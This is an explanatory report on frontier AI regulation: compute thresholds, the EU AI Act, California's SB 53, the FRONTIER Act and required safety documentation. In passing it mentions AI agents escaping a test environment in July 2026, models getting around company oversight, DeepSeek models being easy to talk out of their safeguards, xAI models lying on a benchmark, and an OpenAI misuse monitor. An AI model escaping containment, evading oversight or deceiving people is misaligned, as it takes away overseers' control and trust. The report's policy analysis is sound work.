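# Deployment rules and training-compute limits for frontier AI

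## Two points at which a frontier model can be regulated

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the newest systems from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company that develops such a model and offers it to others is called its provider, or "frontier developer" in US laws. A government can regulate a frontier model at two points. It can limit how much computation the provider may use for training, the process that produces the model. Or it can regulate deployment, when the provider lets others use the model, by requiring documentation, incident reports and, if necessary, withdrawal. The main laws in force in December 2026 focus on deployment and the preparations for it. None of them limits training, though one draft bill in the US Congress would let a federal agency come close to doing so.

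### One model, from training to update

A provider begins by choosing the model's architecture and gathering data, much of it from public sources. It then runs pre-training, in which computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The provider then refines the model by training it on narrower tasks (fine-tuning), steering it towards answers that people prefer, and teaching it to use tools. According to a law-review article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, these refinements need far less computation than pre-training, at least for the models of its day. A limit on training applies before the finished model exists, which is feasible in principle because a provider can estimate in advance how much computation a run will take.

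When training ends, the provider has a working model that nobody outside the company has used. Staff test it for dangerous abilities and may already rely on it for the company's own research and programming. The breach of July 2026, in which AI agents got out of a provider's test environment, happened at this stage. The US government has some involvement here through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

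A deployment rule's wording determines whether it covers this interval. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill of the summer, defines "deploy" as letting an outside party use a model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A provider could therefore give outside testers access to its model, or let thousands of employees use it, without deploying it under this definition. The bill addresses internal use separately by requiring a large provider's published safety framework to cover the decision to use a model inside the company as well as the decision to release it.

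A provider can release a model as a hosted service or with open weights. In a hosted service, the weights stay on machines that the provider controls, and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run them. If a regulator later wants the model off the market, the provider can shut down a hosted model but not the copies on other people's machines.

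Every answer the model gives after release also takes computation. One request needs very little, but according to the law-review article, the total for a widely used model can exceed the computation used in training by several orders of magnitude. A limit on training does not restrict this later computation.

Providers also keep changing a model once it is on the market, which makes the two points harder to separate. The FRONTIER Act adds the computation of later fine-tuning to the model's total. It also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the provider deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Adding a feature can qualify as a substantial modification, as can publishing the weights of a model that was previously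 only hosted. The provider must then publish a new transparency report, much as it would for a new model.

### Compute thresholds and compute limits

"Compute" can mean the hardware that runs AI or the amount of calculation a task takes. Laws that count training compute use the word in the second sense and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. The law-review article compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

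A chip that continuously performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which the FRONTIER Act applies. Ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. Faster chips would shorten the time but not change the total number of operations. Even specialists confuse this total with speed. CSIS defines FLOPs as operations per second, and a law that copied that definition would regulate how fast computers run instead of how many operations they perform in total.

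A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which certain requirements apply to a model or its provider. Training above the threshold remains legal. A compute limit, or cap, prohibits training above a certain amount, either entirely or without permission.

Suppose a provider plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a threshold of 10²⁶, it may go ahead but must provide whatever documents and reports the law requires for models of that size. Under a limit of 10²⁶, it must cut the run to a third, obtain permission or drop the plan. A threshold can work tolerably even if the authority learns the total compute only after training, since many of the duties apply later anyway. A limit requires someone to know the figure before the run ends, because the model already exists once the run is over.

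*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* justifies thresholds by their convenience as much as by risk. Training compute is quantifiable, a provider can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also covers a few rich companies but not universities and small firms. Because compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be, the article recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". This imprecision would matter more for a limit on training compute, since what a company may do would depend on the number alone.

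Governments have so far used training compute to decide which models or companies their rules cover. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The EU AI Act and the laws of California and New York also use compute thresholds. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the state laws and the EU's code of practice, and found four recurring duties: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. None of these duties limits how large a model a provider can train. California's SB 1047, a much more demanding bill that never became law, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but it also set no limit on training compute.

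Two proposals in Congress go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This is an emergency power over particular models rather than a general limit. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closer to a general limit. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would allow CAISI to hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. Compute is an obvious input, so CAISI could presumably use this power to limit training compute. The draft leaves that choice to the agency, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

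### The instruments and their status in December 2026

| Instrument | Key dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted 13 June 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, the Commission's power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never became law |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
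| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by early June 2026 | Approved; the FRONTIER Act's sponsors list it among state statutes |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not passed; a revised version is now also on the table |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Presented around the start of December 2026 | A Senate bill and a discussion draft |
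| Senate negotiations | Terms reported September 2026 | Stalled by 29 September |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 30 September 2026 | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 |

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after heavy industry opposition. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure, and Newsom signed it. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. CSIS interprets this sequence as an experiment in which the strictest versions failed and those closest to existing company practice passed.

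At the federal level, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters account of separate Senate talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were discussing whether to require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws, but had published no text. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. None of the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted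 on 4 December came from these talks.

The White House chose voluntary commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories of a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. A "morally binding" promise carries no statutory penalty, so a company that misses these dates risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later.

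### The federal override of state law

The state laws may not last. Congress can override state law on subjects it regulates, a power called preemption, and the Trump administration has wanted it to do so for AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined cuts in federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order could not repeal state statutes, so the question of preemption went back to Congress.

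One of several federal proposals was the Great American AI Act, a broad discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, under the draft's central bargain, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years but could still regulate their use. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this language could apply to all three state frontier laws.

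Obernolte and Trahan then carried the draft's frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed the override. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Section 9 bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, protections for minors, procurement rules, and power to regulate "deployers and users". Deployers are businesses that use a model, such as a hospital or an employer, and not the provider that releases it. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Because all three were already on the books or approved, it is unclear how a bar on "new" obligations would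 apply to them, and a provider would want the final text to settle whether existing duties fall away.

The sponsors argue, in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that a uniform national standard prevents a patchwork of state rules. The evidence for a patchwork is mixed. The state laws share most of their structure, which makes it easier to comply with several at once, but Illinois requires outside audits that California and New York leave optional. CSIS, by contrast, argues that state experiments should inform a federal law and that Washington should stop treating them as an obstacle. A federal law weaker than the strictest state law would also reduce the protection that people in that state already have.

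By December the politics had changed. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills then under consideration, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. A drawback of the revision is that Obernolte has not formally joined it, and of the three bills only the SAFE AI Act has a sponsor from each party. Any bill this Congress does not pass lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

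## Deciding which providers and models are covered

None of these laws applies to every AI company, so each needs a test to identify frontier models and their providers. A test that is too broad makes small firms write safety documents for models that pose no danger, while one that is too narrow can let a dangerous model reach the market without outside review. California passed SB 53 in 2025, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices the state must make in implementing it.

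### The tests a drafter can use

Most laws combine several tests, of which training compute is the most common. Revenue and development spending measure the company and come from its accounts, although a law has to define which spending counts as AI development. A capability test measures what the model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network unaided. This comes closest to the harm that legislators want to prevent, but the result is available only after training and depends on how hard the testers try. A legislature can also let a regulator designate individual models, which is flexible but leaves providers less certain whether they are covered.

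The EU AI Act uses compute, capability and designation to decide which models it covers. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Since this is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls this the most concrete threshold regime now in force. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of business users. Lighter duties start at about 10²³ FLOP, the level from which the Commission's July 2025 guidelines classify a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video.

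Most requirements in California's SB 53 apply only to companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a "large frontier developer" as one with gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill's drafters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead used a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, but the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when signing it replaced this with California's revenue test.

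### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, compute determines whether a company is covered, and revenue and spending then determine how much it must do. The tests below come from the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, and the duties come from the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports for new or substantially modified models; reports of critical safety incidents |
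| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

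Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. A company's affiliates count towards its figures, which makes it harder to escape a tier by splitting the business. Development spending includes training, modification, security and evaluation. It counts whether the company books it as an expense or as an investment, so changing the accounting method would not move a company down a tier.

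A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a given tier, which sometimes produces odd results. A company with $80 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending counts as large. One with $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending also counts only as large, because its spending is too low for a higher tier. A laboratory that has spent $4 billion stays in the lowest tier if it has no revenue.

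The FRONTIER Act assesses a company on the first day of every month, based on the previous 36 months, while California's SB 53 uses the previous calendar year. A provider whose revenue jumps from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large under SB 53 until January 2028.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, as saying that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That describes the top tier, which would probably hold about five companies. The lowest tier would cover any company, whatever its size, that starts a large enough training run. These figures could still change. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of her updated version on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow.

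### Counting training compute

Engineers estimate the compute used to train today's language models as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that software splits the training text into. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Many models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only "active" parameters, those used to process a given token.

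Suppose a provider trains a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training compute so far, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than a fifth of California's 10²⁶. The provider then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is trained to repeat what led to good answers. If this takes another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁶, which puts the model over both thresholds even though its number of parameters hasn't changed.

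SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Neither is explicit about whether this includes the computation the model uses to write its practice answers, as well as the training on those answers. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six, so if the provider trains once on every token the model writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the reinforcement-learning compute. Without that quarter, the total in the example falls to 8.55 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold. The FRONTIER Act refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both, but a drafter could remove the doubt with a few words. The Commission's guidelines are clearer on a related point, since they count the computation a provider uses to generate synthetic training data.

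A similar doubt arises when one company fine-tunes another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The American texts set no such fraction and count the original run together with any modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a literal reading, a small firm that lightly adapts an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP might become a frontier developer.

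Providers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. For example, 25,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 104 days for the reinforcement learning in the example. The Commission accepts either method and allows a 30% margin of error. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act state no margin, so it may be unclear whether they cover a provider whose estimate is 8% above the threshold.

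In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate training compute before a large pre-training run starts. The FRONTIER Act also applies early in principle, since a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run above 10²⁶. But only large and very large developers must register, so a new laboratory in the lowest tier could train for months before the government heard of it. SB 53 requires no comparable notice, and companies work out for themselves whether the law applies to them.

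Outsiders can check these figures only roughly. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's size and data, or from the hardware and training time, when providers disclose them. Otherwise it infers compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the estimate for the example model could fall anywhere between 4.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁶, below or above the US threshold. The researchers did not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which compute at length before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. A regulator that wants to verify a provider's number therefore needs the provider's own records.

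### How many models and companies each line catches

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP runs to about mid-2025 and contains 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers. Its researchers could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded that threshold. The developers include American and Chinese companies, France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶) have estimates above 10²⁶. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment also reported that only a few models exceeded California's 10²⁶ threshold, though it counted OpenAI among their developers and expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

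These counts are more than a year old, and providers have trained several generations of models since, so the present totals must be higher, especially above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The EU's threshold would then cover three to nine times as many models as Epoch AI listed in 2025. Many would be far behind the frontier. For example, GPT-4, released in 2023 and long obsolete, is above the threshold at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵.

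The choice between the two thresholds became a political dispute in October 2026, when a bill drafted by Anthropic circulated in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The technology investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Cost figures give the objection some support. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Whether the bill would burden such a company depends on the duties it imposes, since a low threshold with light duties may cost the company less than a high threshold with heavy duties.

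### Arguments over compute as a proxy for risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that more compute tends to produce more capable models, that more capable models can do more harm, and that compute is difficult to reduce without giving up performance. Both this paper and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Heim co-wrote, treat the threshold only as a first filter. Regulators would examine the models above it more closely before choosing safety measures.

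Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed the link between compute and risk in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Small models often outperform larger, older ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, released only seven months earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute by the formula above. Hooker proposed replacing a fixed threshold with one that changes with each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

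The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hooker's comparison shows that a fixed amount of compute produces more capable models each year, which is a good reason not to set a permanent compute threshold in law. But a threshold can still work as a first filter if reaching the frontier in any given year takes a lot of compute, and the comparison doesn't show otherwise. Models that fall below the threshold but are still close to the frontier are a more serious problem.

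### Capable models below the line

One way to build such a model is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 5 trillion tokens, and its provider uses them to train a 20-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the small model takes 6 × 10²³, so the total is about a quarter of the EU's threshold. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it may keep much of the ability that worried the regulator.

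The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Hochul's amendments came later, so a provider should check the final text before relying on that clause. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent clause. Even a very large developer's safety framework has to cover only "each frontier model", which leaves out a distilled model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

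Computation at the time of use is a wider gap, because it can make a model more capable without extra training. A provider can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none bases any obligation on this computation. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not count it towards their thresholds either. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation while answering. These figures are illustrative, and the paper does not measure how much training such computation can replace. A hundredfold reduction would take a model from California's threshold to well below the EU's.

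This later computation would be hard to count because it depends on how customers use the model, so a provider cannot know the total on the day of release. Ansari proposes keeping the training threshold as a "pre-screen" and adding separate controls while the model is running. The Commission can also designate models with low training compute, taking account of what they do in use, but somebody has to notice such a model first.

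Training is also becoming more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The same trend would weaken a fixed cap on training compute, because developers could train more capable models under it each year.

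The Chinese company DeepSeek is an early example. It reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The Carnegie Endowment noted that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's later models either. But tests by the US government's CAISI found those models far easier to hijack and to talk out of their safeguards than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests measured how well the models resist misuse and did not establish that DeepSeek's models could do as much damage as the OpenAI and Anthropic models if misused.

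### Keeping the threshold up to date

As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford large training runs, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. But as training methods improve, dangerous abilities become possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

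The laws differ in how their thresholds can be changed. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new act of Parliament. The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to review its compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, taking account of advances in hardware and algorithms, but the official could only raise them. If a new training method made dangerous abilities possible at 10²⁵ FLOP, only Congress could lower the compute threshold in response. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and affect only later obligations.

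California's legislature kept the power to decide which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust this by regulation. The final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations each year, starting in 2027. This gives companies more certainty, but the recommendations take effect only if legislators pass another bill.

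A moving threshold would need less upkeep. A law could cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest known training run, so that old models dropped out as the frontier advanced. But providers would find it harder to predict whether next year's model would be covered, and the regulator would need reliable figures for the largest run, which providers often keep secret. The law would also stop covering old models that attackers can still misuse, even after better ones exist.

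### Regulating the company instead of the model

Revenue tests also leave a gap, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, such a company escapes the duties for large developers. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap because its lowest tier has no revenue test, so the company would owe transparency and incident reports from the start. But the requirements for a published safety framework and a yearly audit apply only to companies with at least some revenue, and a company without sales may face less pressure from customers to prove that its models are safe. Congress could close the gap by letting high spending place a company in a higher tier even without revenue. The compute test would still exclude companies that spend heavily on AI without training frontier models.

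Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose making the company the main object of regulation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law would cover companies based on a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development, for instance above $1 billion. The regulator would then examine how each company manages risk across its work, much as a bank supervisor examines a bank instead of approving each loan.

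This addresses several problems with compute thresholds. A distilled model from a covered company could come under the rules at any size, and so could a model that gets its ability from long computation at the time of use. The company would not have to recalculate its status after each round of reinforcement learning. Its internal use of unreleased models would also naturally be visible to the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company could spend $20 billion on AI and have no obligations if it had never started a training run above 10²⁶ operations.

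A spending test has the opposite weakness, because it misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply by distillation, by adapting an open-weight model or by finding a better training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore suits risks from the largest laboratories better than risks from the spread of frontier abilities to everyone else. For small companies, a law would still need some test of the model itself. The EU's power to designate models is the only such test in these laws that does not require the model to cross a compute threshold first. A spending test also depends on what counts as AI research, since a cloud company's data centres may serve its own training runs, its customers or both.

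## Writing and checking the required documentation

Most of a provider's work under these laws is writing documents and keeping them accurate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, provides the reasoning for this approach and recommends "trust but verify". Companies understand their models best, so the state trusts them to choose their own safety practices, but they must disclose enough for others to check those practices. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may mean acting only after serious harm.

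The table shows who receives each document and when. The EU column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. The AI Office is the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

| Document | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ready at least two weeks before release; full text to the AI Office within five working days | On the company's website; large developers only |
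| Technical documentation | Ready by release; to the AI Office on request, and in part to businesses that build on the model | Not required |
| Report on each model | Full text to the AI Office by release | On the company's website by release |
| Risk from internal use | No separate document | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Updates | Framework assessed yearly; reports on the most capable models reviewed every six months | Framework reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days |

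New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act require much the same documents as SB 53. The FRONTIER Act differs mainly in who checks them.

### The safety framework

The framework comes first because later documents report on how the provider has followed it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also deal with risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. But the law only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company could cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

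The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it must define tiers of risk, justify them, and state which safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier. Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Under *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act, a provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it meets its obligations by other adequate means.

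OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller one it prepares under the EU Code. It defines three tiers of cyberattack capability. A Tier 1 model offers little beyond known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help.

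### Technical documentation

Only the EU requires a separate technical file. Article 53 of the AI Act divides it into two parts for different readers, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out. The first part, described in Annex XI, is for the authorities. It covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and data, energy use and training compute. The AI Office can use the compute figure to check whether a model has crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the provider adds its evaluation methods and results, including any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

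The second part, under Annex XII, is for businesses that build products on the model. A hospital software company, for example, needs to know what the model can and cannot do, what inputs it accepts and how to connect it to other systems. The Code provides a Model Documentation Form for both parts, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical file, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source models with systemic risk must still meet the additional safety requirements. The exemption Hogan Lovells describes therefore matters mostly to smaller models.

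### The report on each model

When a company releases a frontier model in California, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. Developers may include all this in a system card, the technical report that AI companies commonly publish with a new model.

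The EU's counterpart is the Safety and Security Model Report, in which the provider explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the model did as well as its score. The AI Office receives the full report, while the public may see only a summary. California's law entitles the public to more but does not give a state agency a fuller version of the report.

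SB 53 also lets a company redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

A model can pose risks inside the company long before its transparency report is due at release. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They file it through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Only staff with a specific need may read the summary, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

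A weakness in SB 53's wording is that a company summarises only the assessments it has made, so a company that makes few has little to report. The company's framework must explain how it assesses internal use, but the law does not let the office order a new assessment.

The EU has no regular report of this kind, but a provider may have to produce the full set of EU documents even for a model with no outside customers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal work is exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

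### Updates

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It can therefore weaken a promise, release a model under the weaker version and explain the change afterwards. The developer must also publish a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but its own framework sets out how it decides which modifications are substantial.

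A Google release in February 2026 shows how much can depend on that decision. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, recounts that Google then updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

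The EU Code requires a provider to update its model report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. The provider must also check every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI's framework lists exceptions to the six-month update, including one for when the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

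### Judging a document from outside

Outsiders can check a promise if they know what observation would show that it had been broken. xAI's framework of August 2025 meets this standard because it ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a programming model a week later that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model for programming, but anyone could compare the score with the limit. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit, which also shows how a company can aim for a fixed number.

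Outsiders cannot always check a precise figure. OpenAI built an automated monitor to spot dangerous requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, its February 2026 programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor caught 77.8% of such requests in a deliberately difficult test. OpenAI wrote the test, so nobody else can repeat it without the questions. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat their tests. Governor Hochul's later amendments may have changed this duty.

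Whether a framework binds the company depends on its wording as well as the law. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates risk with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" seek outside advice. A regulator would struggle to prove a breach of either provision. A stronger promise would specify what is measured, which result triggers action, what that action is and who decides.

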